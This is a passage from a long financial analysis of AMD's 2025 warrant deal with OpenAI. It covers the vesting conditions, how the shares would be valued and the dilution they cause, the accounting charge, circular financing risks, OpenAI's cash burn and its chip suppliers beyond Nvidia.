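5. AMD issues the shares within five business days, or later if OpenAI first needs approval from competition authorities.

If OpenAI pays in shares, it receives the number it claims × (market price − $0.01) ÷ market price, where the market price is an average over the previous five trading days. At $484, OpenAI would give up about 413 of its 20 million shares.

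OpenAI loses any shares that are unvested, or vested but not yet exercisable, when the warrant expires on 5 October 2030 or if AMD ends the purchase agreement early for cause. It would therefore lose shares for chips it had already bought if it had not met the technical conditions by then. OpenAI keeps the shares it could already have claimed, because the warrant converts them automatically.

### Why a price above $600 is not enough

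OpenAI could not have received any shares under the warrant in autumn 2026, whatever AMD's share price, because AMD had not yet delivered the first gigawatt. The $600 share-price target applies only to the final tranche, which also requires OpenAI to have bought all six gigawatts.

AMD's shares came close to the target that autumn. According to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026), they closed at $504.80 on 30 October after falling 10.88% in a day. The previous close was therefore about $566, 6% below the target.

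The vesting schedule is secret, so it is unclear whether an early peak in AMD's share price would count. If the price only has to reach $600 at some point before the warrant expires, a brief rise in 2026 could satisfy the condition years before OpenAI finishes buying. If the price has to be at least $600 when the purchases are complete, OpenAI could buy six gigawatts and still not receive the last shares. AMD also has not said whether one day's closing price is enough or the average has to stay high for weeks.

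The targets for the earlier tranches are lower and also undisclosed. AMD's shares traded at about $165 just before the deal and $453 on 23 November 2026, so they have probably passed some of those targets already. The early tranches now depend mostly on deliveries and the technical and commercial conditions.

None of the shares had vested by 26 September 2026, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026), which cites AMD's quarterly filing. On 23 November, AMD registered for resale the shares covered by OpenAI's and Meta's warrants. Scott (2026) reported in *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* that AMD did not expect either warrant to become exercisable within 60 days of 18 November. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to receive any shares before mid-January 2027.

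The registration lets OpenAI and Meta sell shares to the public once they have them, a right AMD had promised OpenAI in October 2025. It does not mean that vesting is close, and it does not raise any money for AMD.

### What the shares are worth

The table values all 160 million shares at three prices and divides each total by six gigawatts. The last two columns compare the results with AMD's likely revenue of $12 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt.

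| AMD share price | All 160 million shares | Per gigawatt | Discount if a gigawatt costs $20 billion | Discount if it costs $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $165 (just before the deal) | $26.4 billion | $4.4 billion | 22% | 37% |
| $484 (3 November 2026) | $77.4 billion | $12.9 billion | 65% | 108% |
| $600 (final target) | $96.0 billion | $16.0 billion | 80% | 133% |

A discount above 100% means that the shares would be worth more than the chips. This is possible because AMD agreed to a set number of shares, and their price almost tripled in the following 13 months.

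The first two rows overstate what OpenAI would receive, because the final tranche vests only if AMD's share price reaches $600. If that tranche held a third of the shares, OpenAI could earn at most about 107 million shares at a price of $484. Those shares would be worth $8.6 billion per gigawatt, a discount of 43 to 72%.

The $165 row is the best guide to the discount AMD thought it was giving, but 22 to 37% is an upper limit because it was uncertain that AMD's shares would reach $600. In October 2025, that required them to more than triple.

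Standard option-pricing methods give a rough estimate of how much the $600 condition reduced the value of the final tranche. The estimate here assumes that AMD's shares have a volatility of 50% a year, that interest rates are 4% and that the price has to touch $600 only once. At signing, a share that OpenAI would receive only if the price reached $600 by October 2030 was worth about half as much as an ordinary share, or roughly $80. With AMD's price at $484, it was worth about nine-tenths of an ordinary share, or nearly $450. The value of the final tranche has risen more than fivefold, before allowing for the chance that OpenAI stops buying.

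OpenAI might not be able to turn the full value into cash either. It could sell a few million shares without much effect on the price, but selling 160 million quickly would push the price down.

The discount also changes much faster than ordinary chip prices. AMD's share price fell from about $566 on 29 October 2026 to $466.84 on 2 November, two trading days later. That cut the value of 160 million shares by about $16 billion, about as much as AMD may charge for a gigawatt of chips.

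### How the warrant affects OpenAI's decisions

The warrant gives OpenAI a strong reason to buy the five gigawatts it has not committed to. If each gigawatt earned an equal tranche, buying one more would bring OpenAI shares worth about $13 billion at AMD's early November share price, as long as it met the other conditions. A competing chipmaker would have to offer far cheaper or far better chips to match that.

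But this incentive shrinks when AMD's share price falls, which is probably when AMD would most need the orders. If AMD's chips disappointed customers or demand for AI weakened, the price could fall below the targets for the remaining tranches, and OpenAI would then lose little by stopping its purchases.

The warrant also gives OpenAI a financial interest in AMD's reputation, because each extra dollar on AMD's share price is worth $160 million to OpenAI if it earns all the shares. When Brockman appeared at CES, he was therefore endorsing AMD on behalf of a prospective shareholder as well as a customer. His account of OpenAI's shortage of computing power may still be accurate, but it is not the view of a disinterested buyer.

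### Meta's matching warrant

Meta's warrant matches OpenAI's in size, price and final target, and expires on 23 February 2031. According to AMD's filing, as published by Boardroom Alpha, Meta must also meet technical and commercial conditions before it can claim vested shares.

Meta's first tranche depends on the "shipment" of one "gigawatt equivalent" of chips, while OpenAI's depends on the "delivery" of one gigawatt. Shipment comes before delivery, so Meta might reach its milestone slightly sooner with the same number of chips. The word "equivalent" suggests that AMD and Meta agreed on a rule for converting chips into gigawatts.

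Meta's discount looks even larger than OpenAI's. Colliander (2026), in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, cites a Reuters report that Meta may buy up to $60 billion of chips over five years. If that covers all six gigawatts, Meta would pay about $10 billion per gigawatt, less than OpenAI's likely price. That would fit the report that Meta is mostly buying a cut-down chip. If AMD's shares were at $600 when Meta finished buying, Meta would receive shares worth $96 billion for spending $60 billion.

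### What happens to other shareholders

AMD would create new shares for OpenAI, so existing shareholders would own a smaller percentage of the company. AMD had 1,656,317,509 shares outstanding on 18 November 2026, according to Scott. The table uses that number and assumes that OpenAI and Meta earn all the shares available under their warrants.

| | OpenAI alone | OpenAI and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| New shares | 160 million | 320 million |
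| Increase in the number of shares | 9.7% | 19.3% |
| New holders' part of the enlarged company | 8.8% | 16.2% |
| What a 1% stake becomes | 0.91% | 0.84% |

Press accounts put the combined dilution at either 16% or about 20%. The 16% figure is the share of AMD that OpenAI and Meta would own together, while the 20% figure is the number of new shares as a percentage of existing ones. Existing shareholders would lose 16% of the company, as their stake would fall from 100% to about 84%.

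AMD does not need its shareholders to authorise more stock for the warrant. It had issued 1.7 billion of the four billion shares its charter allowed, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter.

To cancel the dilution, AMD would have to buy back 160 million shares, which would cost $77 billion at $484 a share. At the end of March 2026, it had $12.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it had spent $221 million on buybacks that quarter.

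Dilution does not necessarily make existing shareholders poorer, because a smaller part of a more valuable company can be worth more. To keep earnings per share level after issuing OpenAI's shares, AMD has to make 9.7% more profit than it otherwise would have. In the third quarter of 2026 its adjusted profit was about $3.5 billion, so it would have needed about $340 million more. The first gigawatt alone should bring several billion dollars in gross profit. AMD forecast that the deal would be "highly accretive", meaning it would raise adjusted earnings per share considerably. That forecast is therefore believable while OpenAI is buying.

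OpenAI's purchases could end in 2030, but the extra shares would remain. AMD would then have to keep OpenAI as a customer or replace it to stop earnings per share from falling.

### The $1.1 billion charge

AMD recorded a non-cash charge of $1,097 million, or 66 cents a share, for the two warrants in the third quarter of 2026. Neither deal had reduced AMD's reported earnings before.

The charge came in that quarter because AMD had begun delivering the chips. OpenAI and Meta earn their shares by buying chips, so the cost builds up with sales rather than from the day AMD signed the contracts. AMD's first-quarter statement of shareholders' equity included shares and stock awards for employees but nothing for the warrants.

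AMD also revalues the warrants every quarter, mainly according to its share price. Colliander points out that their cost on paper therefore rises as AMD's shares do better, which can seem backwards. A fall in the share price should lower it.

Under American accounting rules, a company that gives shares to a customer generally deducts their value on the grant date from its revenue from that customer. It records later changes in value caused by the share price elsewhere in the income statement. AMD describes the $1,097 million as a revaluation, so that amount most likely did not reduce the $13.4 billion of sales it reported.

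AMD reported earnings of $1.46 a share, and adjusted earnings of $2.09, which exclude the charge. The gap is slightly smaller than the charge because the other adjustments roughly cancelled out. Companies use adjusted earnings to show their performance without items they consider unrelated to their operations. A revaluation fits that description fairly well because it depends on the stock market and, as Eastmoney noted, does not affect free cash flow.

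Even so, investors should not treat the warrants as free. Without them, AMD would probably have had to charge OpenAI less for the chips, which would also have reduced adjusted earnings. Some of the cost will eventually show up in adjusted earnings per share, since AMD will divide its profit among more shares.

The third-quarter charge is a poor guide to the total cost. At $484 a share, the 320 million shares under both warrants were worth about $155 billion, and the charge was 0.7% of that. AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, told analysts in November that she expected the quarterly revaluations to grow. She also said that dilution would begin only when the customers met their conditions, and that AMD expected to say more about the timing during 2027.

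### Whether AMD's shareholders are paying for the chips

Critics of the deal argue that AMD is buying its own sales with its shareholders' money. The warrant's tax section supports part of this argument. In it, AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat the arrangement as "a sales discount or allowance" on the chips and not as payment for services, so it is hard to argue that AMD gave OpenAI the shares mainly for its engineering advice.

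The usual reply is that OpenAI gets shares only if it buys chips and AMD's share price rises. Scott writes that existing shareholders "absorb pain only when AMD is also winning". This is a good defence of the final tranche, because the $600 target is a price per share and investors already know about the dilution when they decide what to pay. Someone who owned AMD shares at $165 would see their value more than triple if the price reached $600, even with the dilution.

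The reply is weaker for the earlier tranches, whose targets AMD may already have passed. AMD's share price can also rise for reasons unrelated to OpenAI, such as its booming server CPU sales, and OpenAI would still benefit. If the price fell after a tranche vested, OpenAI would keep its shares, and other shareholders would bear both the dilution and the loss.

By paying OpenAI in shares rather than through an ordinary discount, AMD protected its shareholders if the deal failed but agreed to give up much more if it succeeded. A 25% discount would have cost AMD $3 billion to $5 billion per gigawatt whether or not the company did well. The warrant costs AMD nothing if OpenAI never completes the first gigawatt, and relatively little if AMD's shares stay near $165. At a share price of $600, it costs $16 billion per gigawatt.

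That was a reasonable trade in October 2025. AMD had about 5% of the market and had not yet finished the chip, and a large order from OpenAI could make other customers take it seriously. AMD's shares jumped when the companies announced the deal, which suggests investors thought it was worth more than the dilution. A lasting rise of about 10% in AMD's total value would have compensated them for OpenAI's 160 million shares.

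The warrant looks expensive at late 2026 prices, because AMD could now probably sell many of OpenAI's racks to other companies without giving them shares. Bob O'Donnell of the research firm Technalysis told Reuters that the incentives had probably played a role in some of AMD's sales, but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more. If O'Donnell is right, AMD paid more than it needed to, though it could not have known that before it had a finished chip to sell.

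## Where the money comes from and who bears the risk

Cloud companies and their lenders will probably pay for most of the AMD chips in OpenAI's first gigawatt, and OpenAI will repay them in rent over several years. OpenAI still relies on investors to cover its losses, so everyone involved depends on its revenue continuing to grow very fast. Critics call such arrangements circular financing, a criticism that is weak for the first gigawatt but stronger for the later ones.

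### The charge of circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer money, or something worth money, and the customer spends it on the supplier's products. Mild forms are common, as when a carmaker lends a buyer the price of a car. In *Meta, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calls the practice "ordinary" and asks where its cost appears in each company's accounts.

The case against AI chip deals goes like this:

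1. The supplier gives the customer something of value.
2. The customer uses it to buy chips it could not otherwise afford.
3. The sales raise the supplier's share price, which makes it easier to offer the next customer the same terms.

If all this is true, the supplier's revenue overstates real demand for its chips, and a fall in its share price could also reduce its sales.

OpenAI has not yet received any AMD shares under the warrant. It gets the first shares only after AMD delivers the first gigawatt of chips, so it cannot use them to pay for those chips, but it could use them to help pay for the next ones. If the tranches are equal, the shares from the first gigawatt would be worth almost $13 billion at AMD's early November share price, or at least 65% of the likely price of a second gigawatt.

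The second step partly applies to the companies that buy chips on OpenAI's behalf. AMD's venture arm and the investment firm Magnetar led TensorWave's $350 million funding round in June, which valued the company at $1.55 billion, according to ServerNews' *TensorWave привлекла $350 млн на расширение ИИ-облака с AMD Instinct* (2026). The chips for TensorWave's OpenAI contract should cost about $5.5 billion to $9 billion, so the round would cover only 4 to 6% of that cost.

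AMD's other support for cloud companies is larger. In its filing for the second quarter of 2026, AMD disclosed that it had guaranteed up to $4.1 billion of rent on business partners' data centres, with leases of up to 15 years. It has also promised to rent computing power from cloud companies for several years, though it owes less if they find other customers. That promise protects a cloud company if it can't find enough customers, which should make lenders more willing to finance it. AMD does not name the companies, so it is unclear whether any will serve OpenAI.

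The third step is the hardest to test because the investors who pushed up AMD's share price were probably counting on OpenAI's future orders, but also had AMD's growing server CPU sales to consider.

### Shares, cash and guarantees

Nvidia has supported OpenAI with cash. In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In early 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round.

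Nvidia has also guaranteed $105 billion for PORTS-Pike, a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use. In return, OpenAI promised to install only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer and interim chief executive, said in November that the guarantee applies only once the financing, land, power and purchases of computing equipment are under way. The campus appears to be the ten-gigawatt site that OpenAI leased from SB Energy in August. If so, OpenAI must put its AMD racks elsewhere.

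AMD's deal with Anthropic also involves cash. AMD's filing lists conditional investment commitments of up to $5 billion through 2028. It does not name the recipient, but the amount and date match the Anthropic deal that Constantin reported. Anthropic's two gigawatts should cost $24 billion to $40 billion, so the full $5 billion would cover 13 to 21% of that.

| Arrangement | What the supplier provides | Who loses if demand for AI fails |
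|---|---|---|
| AMD's warrant to OpenAI | New shares, after purchases | AMD's other shareholders, through dilution from any shares OpenAI has already earned |
| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | Cash in exchange for OpenAI shares | Nvidia, up to the full amount it has invested |
| AMD's investment in Anthropic | Up to $5 billion in cash through 2028 | AMD, up to the amount it has paid by then |
| Nvidia's guarantee for PORTS-Pike | A promise to cover up to $105 billion | Nvidia, if it has to make the payments it guaranteed |

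The warrant is the safest of these for the supplier because AMD spends no cash and issues shares only after a sale. With a cash investment, the supplier can lose both the money and the customer. But Anthropic is a less risky investment than OpenAI. It raised more than $100 billion when it went public in November 2026, so it hardly needs AMD's money to buy chips.

AMD has larger risks outside the warrant. Besides the rent guarantees and the Anthropic investment, it had signed leases for data centres and other property with total payments of $14 billion, and these leases had not yet begun. It has not disclosed how much of this space it will use itself. These commitments are large for a company that had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, even though most of the payments are years away.

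### Whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI is growing quickly but spends far more than it earns. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). It expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, so it spent roughly $2.35 for every dollar of revenue.

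The ratio was slightly worse in 2025, when OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, put that year's loss at $38.5 billion, well above TechSpot's $21 billion. TechSpot's figure is spending minus revenue, while Zitron's probably includes non-cash accounting charges.

Cash burn, the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds the cash its business brings in, is a better measure of how long OpenAI's money will last. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and $40 billion in 2027. In June, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) reported forecasts of $25 billion for 2026 and $57 billion for 2027. The two-year total has risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion, so OpenAI has mostly brought the spending forward.

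OpenAI will still need more money soon. It had just over $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March and had burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter. If it burns another $41 billion by the end of December, it will have about $32 billion left, plus anything it has raised since March. The $32 billion is less than it expects to burn in 2027.

OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has given investors more time to decide. With that money, it could get through 2027 if revenue triples as planned. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and it did not cut spending, it would burn $75 billion and run out of cash that year. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies.

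OpenAI's computing bills are much larger than these sums. At the end of 2025, it had promised cloud companies about $665 billion through 2030, most of it off its balance sheet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) put its commitments at $750 billion in December 2026. OpenAI plans to spend even more. A July presentation included $856 billion for computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

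The first gigawatt of AMD chips, at $12 billion to $20 billion, would be about 2% of that plan, and all six would be 8 to 14%. The full cost of using AMD would be higher, because OpenAI also has to pay for buildings, electricity and the cloud companies' profits. OpenAI could probably still afford the first gigawatt if it were the only large bill, but it may not be able to pay all its suppliers at once.

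### How renting moves the up-front cost

When OpenAI rents AMD chips from a neocloud, the neocloud pays for them first. *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a similar deal, in which the neocloud Lambda borrowed about $1 billion to buy Nvidia chips that Microsoft would lease. Microsoft gets the chips without paying for them up front, and Lambda has to repay the loan.

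A deal for OpenAI would typically work like this:

1. OpenAI signs a contract to rent computing power for several years.
2. The neocloud uses the contract as security for a loan.
3. It buys the racks with the loan and some of its own money, and AMD receives its payment.
4. OpenAI pays rent once the racks are running, and the lenders take their share first.

The size of the loan depends on the customer's credit. Lenders to CoreWeave, a large neocloud that uses Nvidia chips, advance up to 90 cents on the dollar against contracts with customers that have strong (investment-grade) credit ratings. They advance only 75 cents against other customers' contracts, including those of the leading AI labs, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

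TensorWave has not disclosed how it will finance its OpenAI contract. If lenders covered 75% of the cost of the chips, it would need $1.4 billion to $2.3 billion from other sources, four to seven times what it raised in June. If its customer had a strong credit rating, it would need $550 million to $900 million. TensorWave must therefore raise much more money, find unusually generous lenders or get more help from AMD.

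Interest rates vary just as much. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that loans for AI hardware backed by a Meta contract carried 7% interest, while Fermi paid 12.3 to 16.9% on loans secured by turbines and other equipment. On $5 billion of debt, the difference between 7 and 15% is $400 million a year.

Renting also makes OpenAI's cash position look better in the early years. Between February and July 2026, its expected spending on computing through 2030 rose by about $256 billion, although the February and July estimates may not cover exactly the same costs. Yet its forecast cash burn for the period fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan explains that partners were financing much of the construction. OpenAI still has to pay them, but later.

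The neocloud also bears the risk of delay. Under CoreWeave's contracts, the customer has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the computing power (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave*). If TensorWave has similar terms and its Helios racks are late or unreliable, it could owe interest before OpenAI owes any rent.

### If OpenAI stops after the first gigawatt

Suppose OpenAI's hosts receive the whole first gigawatt by the end of 2027, OpenAI keeps paying its rent, and it orders no more.

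If OpenAI stopped after the first gigawatt, AMD would keep the $12 billion to $20 billion from that gigawatt but could lose $60 billion to $100 billion in later sales. Spread over 2028 to 2030, the lost sales would come to $20 billion to $33 billion a year, or about a fifth to a third of the revenue AMD expects in 2027. The loss would be smaller if other customers bought the chips.

AMD might also be left with parts it no longer needed. At the end of June 2026, it had $30.3 billion in firm commitments, mainly for chip wafers and components but also for software and cloud computing. More than half were due by the end of the year, so AMD seems to make most of its binding orders only months ahead. With a year's notice from OpenAI, AMD could probably adjust its orders. If OpenAI stopped suddenly and AMD had already bought parts for another half a gigawatt, those parts might have cost it $3 billion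 to $5 billion, assuming parts make up half the selling price.

AMD could offer those parts to other Helios customers. It had fewer choices in 2025, when American export controls stopped it from selling its MI308 chip to China. Charges for unsold inventory helped cut its gross margin to 40% in the second quarter of that year, compared with 54% a year later.

If OpenAI stopped after the first gigawatt, it would lose the shares tied to the remaining five. Assuming the shares are split equally across the six gigawatts, OpenAI would keep about 27 million if it met the other conditions and forfeit 133 million. Existing AMD shareholders would give up only 1.6% of the company instead of 8.8%. They would probably still be worse off, because losing such a large customer would likely push the share price down.

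The cloud companies serving the first gigawatt would keep their contracts. TensorWave would still have six years of rent from OpenAI and would probably repay its lenders before the contract ended, since comparable equipment loans last about four and a half years. Companies that had leased buildings or arranged power for a second gigawatt would be most at risk. TensorWave could be one of them, since the data-centre capacity it says it has secured is over four times what OpenAI has rented from it.

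The outcome would be much worse if OpenAI stopped buying because it ran out of money. It might then stop paying rent too, and Dina reported that TensorWave's capacity for OpenAI will have no other tenants. TensorWave's shareholders, including AMD, would take the first losses. Lenders could seize the racks, but they would have to sell or rent them out while other owners were doing the same. AMD would keep the money from the original sale, but it would have to pay rent on any affected buildings it had guaranteed, and its new chips would have to compete with its used ones.

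### The Bank of England's warning and the shortage of computing

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, said that AI investment had supported global growth. But it called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others.

The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The warning about hidden connections applies more strongly to TensorWave's part of the market, because TensorWave lacks the large profits those companies earn from other businesses. AMD supplies TensorWave, owns part of it and may have guaranteed some of its rent, and outsiders cannot tell how much AMD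 would lose if TensorWave failed.

Chipmakers reply that customers want more computing power than the industry can supply. In August, Su said that AI was driving "a significant expansion in demand for compute" across AMD's markets, according to AMD. Eastmoney reported that supply shortages were also a main topic of AMD's November earnings call. This is a good reply to the claim that AMD has to pay people to take its chips.

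The shortage shows signs of easing, at least for some chips. The Information, which first reported the higher cash burn in *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), has also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

The shortage is also weak evidence that the loans are safe. OpenAI's demand contributes to the shortage, and OpenAI pays for much of its computing with investors' money. If they stopped investing, demand could fall quickly even with ChatGPT use unchanged. AMD needs the shortage to last only until it has sold its racks, but lenders who finance racks in 2027 need OpenAI to keep paying until about 2032.

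## Whether the deal reduces OpenAI's reliance on Nvidia

The AMD deal has not led OpenAI to buy less from Nvidia. It gives OpenAI another source of chips. AMD accounts for about a fifth of the capacity that OpenAI's suppliers have announced, but probably no more than a few per cent of what is running. AMD is most useful to OpenAI if a problem affects only Nvidia. It helps much less in a general shortage of chip factories, memory or electricity, because both companies' chips depend on all three.

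### Four meanings of diversification

People who say that OpenAI is diversifying away from Nvidia can mean quite different things:

- OpenAI buys fewer Nvidia chips.
- Nvidia supplies a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power, even if OpenAI buys more Nvidia chips each year.
- OpenAI has other chips it can use when Nvidia cannot deliver enough.
- OpenAI gets better prices or terms from Nvidia because it could buy elsewhere.

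The deal could reduce OpenAI's reliance on Nvidia in one sense without reducing it in others. Suppose a company runs two gigawatts of chips, all from Nvidia, then adds ten more gigawatts from Nvidia and six from AMD. Its Nvidia capacity grows sixfold, but Nvidia's share falls from 100% to 67%. The AMD chips are a fallback only if the company's models run well on them, and they lower Nvidia's prices only if Nvidia is worried about losing the order.

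After the AMD announcement, Altman said that the deal was in addition to OpenAI's work with Nvidia and that OpenAI planned to keep increasing its Nvidia purchases, according to The Decoder's *AMD signs a long-term deal to supply OpenAI* (2025). The article wrongly calls AMD the "primary supplier" of GPUs for OpenAI's future infrastructure. The companies' joint statement calls AMD "a core strategic compute partner", and OpenAI's plans with Nvidia were already larger.

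### OpenAI's chip suppliers in late 2026

Nvidia is still OpenAI's largest supplier, although their original plan has changed. In September 2025 the two companies announced a letter of intent for ten gigawatts, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). The Decoder noted in January 2026 that they had still not finalised the deal, and there is no public sign that it ever became a contract in its original form. In February OpenAI announced a more specific plan for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, with three gigawatts for inference and two for training.

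In August, NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts. That evidently includes the first 4.25 gigawatts at PORTS-Pike, the Ohio campus whose buildings Nvidia is helping to guarantee. The total would rise to about 16 gigawatts if Nvidia extended its support to the remaining 3.75 gigawatts there. Some accounts call PORTS-Pike a ten-gigawatt site because SB Energy and SoftBank will build at least ten gigawatts of power generation for it. That generation supports eight gigawatts of computing equipment, according to NVIDIA (2026).

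The second-largest source is a chip of OpenAI's own. In October 2025 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced ten gigawatts of custom accelerators, to be installed between late 2026 and the end of 2029, according to Converge Digest. OpenAI (2026) unveiled the first, Jalapeño, in June. OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed connectivity expertise, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September that the company had begun shipping the chip to OpenAI. Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* that Tan expected OpenAI to install 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 and thought more than five possible in 2028.

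OpenAI added two smaller suppliers in early 2026. Cerebras, which designs chips to produce answers quickly, will host 750 megawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI in stages through 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). OpenAI also agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's accelerator, through Amazon's cloud. Converge Digest reported that the agreement covers Trainium3 and its successor, which is due from 2027.

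OpenAI rents most of its remaining capacity from cloud companies, and much of that also consists of Nvidia chips. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave run Hopper and Blackwell systems for it, two older generations of Nvidia hardware. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon for cloud computing that also runs on Nvidia hardware (TechSpot, *OpenAI signs $38 billion Amazon Web Services deal for Nvidia-powered cloud compute*). That deal reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft, which had exclusive rights to host it until January 2025, but not its reliance on Nvidia.

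| Source | Announced | Capacity | Share of total | Known to be running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | September 2025, revised in 2026 | About 12 GW, possibly 16 | 39% | Hopper and Blackwell systems, amount undisclosed |
| OpenAI's own chip, with Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 GW | 33% | First chips shipped by early August 2026, no capacity confirmed in service |
| AMD chips | October 2025 | 6 GW, of which 1 GW is binding | 20% | First Helios racks and some older chips, amount undisclosed |
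| Amazon's Trainium | February 2026 | About 2 GW | 7% | Undisclosed |
| Cerebras | January 2026 | 0.75 GW | 2% | Undisclosed |
| Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Various dates | No total in gigawatts | Largely in the Nvidia row | Yes, amount undisclosed |
| Rented from Amazon, first deal | November 2025 | $38 billion, no gigawatts | Probably in the Nvidia row | Undisclosed |
| Rented from Google | By November 2025 | Undisclosed | Not counted | Undisclosed |

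The first five rows add up to 30.75 gigawatts. AMD's share is 19.5%, or 17.3% if Nvidia's total rises to 16 gigawatts. These percentages are approximate because the companies may measure power at different points, and because Nvidia's total includes "existing" commitments while the other totals cover mainly new equipment.

They also give every plan equal weight, however firm it is. If OpenAI bought only the one gigawatt it has promised to buy from AMD but carried out all its other plans, AMD's share would be about 4%. That probably understates AMD's share, since OpenAI may also drop parts of its other plans. Nvidia values its opportunity with OpenAI at roughly $600 billion through 2030. That is 70% of the $856 billion that OpenAI planned in July to spend on computing and infrastructure over nearly the same period. Renting can push some payments past 2030, but OpenAI still seems unlikely to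 install all 30 gigawatts on schedule.

### AMD's share of what is running

None of OpenAI's suppliers has published how many gigawatts it has running for OpenAI, so outsiders can't calculate AMD's exact share. AMD has confirmed only that OpenAI's first Helios racks are online.

OpenAI probably accounts for $600 million to $1.3 billion of AMD's Helios revenue in 2026. At $12 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for roughly 30 to 110 megawatts. If OpenAI has between two and six gigawatts running in total at the end of the year, AMD's new racks would provide roughly 0.5 to 5.5% of that capacity, even if OpenAI had switched on every rack AMD had delivered. The older AMD chips that OpenAI uses through Microsoft would add an unknown but probably small amount.

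The share should grow in 2027. AMD may deliver between half a gigawatt and one gigawatt for OpenAI that year, and Broadcom plans 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño, for a total of 1.8 to 2.3 gigawatts. Leaving aside smaller suppliers, Nvidia would provide less than half of OpenAI's new capacity only if it added less than AMD and Broadcom combined. This is possible, because OpenAI and Nvidia have not published a year-by-year schedule for the five gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems, and PORTS-Pike will not contribute until 2028.

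### Nvidia's sales have kept growing

In January 2026, analysts thought the AMD deal was unlikely to weaken Nvidia's dominance, because Nvidia was selling every AI chip it could make. TMTPost limited that judgment to the near term, while Republic World gave no time limit.

The near-term version of that claim has proved right. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue grew by 74% between October 2025 and July 2026. Its known plans with OpenAI also grew, from at least ten gigawatts to about 12, although the two totals may not cover exactly the same machines.

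The analysts' reasoning also explains why the deal can help OpenAI without hurting Nvidia. If Nvidia has more buyers than chips, it can sell whatever OpenAI does not take to someone else. OpenAI gets computing capacity from AMD that it might not have been able to buy from Nvidia. While chips are scarce, the AMD racks therefore add to OpenAI's Nvidia systems rather than replace them.

This changes if buildings and electricity are scarcer than chips. If a data centre has only 100 megawatts to spare, each AMD rack installed there uses power that other racks, including Nvidia's, could have used. There were signs of such a shortage in 2026, when Tan told analysts that Broadcom could "ship significantly more" AI chips but questioned whether customers could install them on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). If buildings and electricity remain the main limit, OpenAI's AMD orders could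 start to reduce Nvidia's sales.

Nvidia has protected itself against this by securing exclusivity at PORTS-Pike, where OpenAI has a 20-year lease. OpenAI (2026) described the whole site as exclusive to Nvidia, but *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reported that the exclusivity covers only the first half. That fits Nvidia's own figures, which leave out the second half unless Nvidia extends its support. Either way, AMD cannot supply chips for at least 4.25 gigawatts of OpenAI's future data-centre capacity, which is over four times OpenAI's binding order with AMD.

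Besides accelerators, the Ohio agreement covers Nvidia's CPUs, networking and infrastructure software, so OpenAI will depend on Nvidia for nearly everything inside the building. In its other deals, OpenAI has moved away from this dependence. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's use of Broadcom's Ethernet networking as "hedging its bets" against Nvidia's proprietary technology, and TensorWave will also connect OpenAI's Helios racks with Ethernet.

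### Nvidia's share is larger in dollars

Nvidia's share of OpenAI's announced capacity has fallen from nearly 100% a few years ago to 39%. By that measure, OpenAI is clearly diversifying, though its own chip accounts for more of the change than AMD's chips do.

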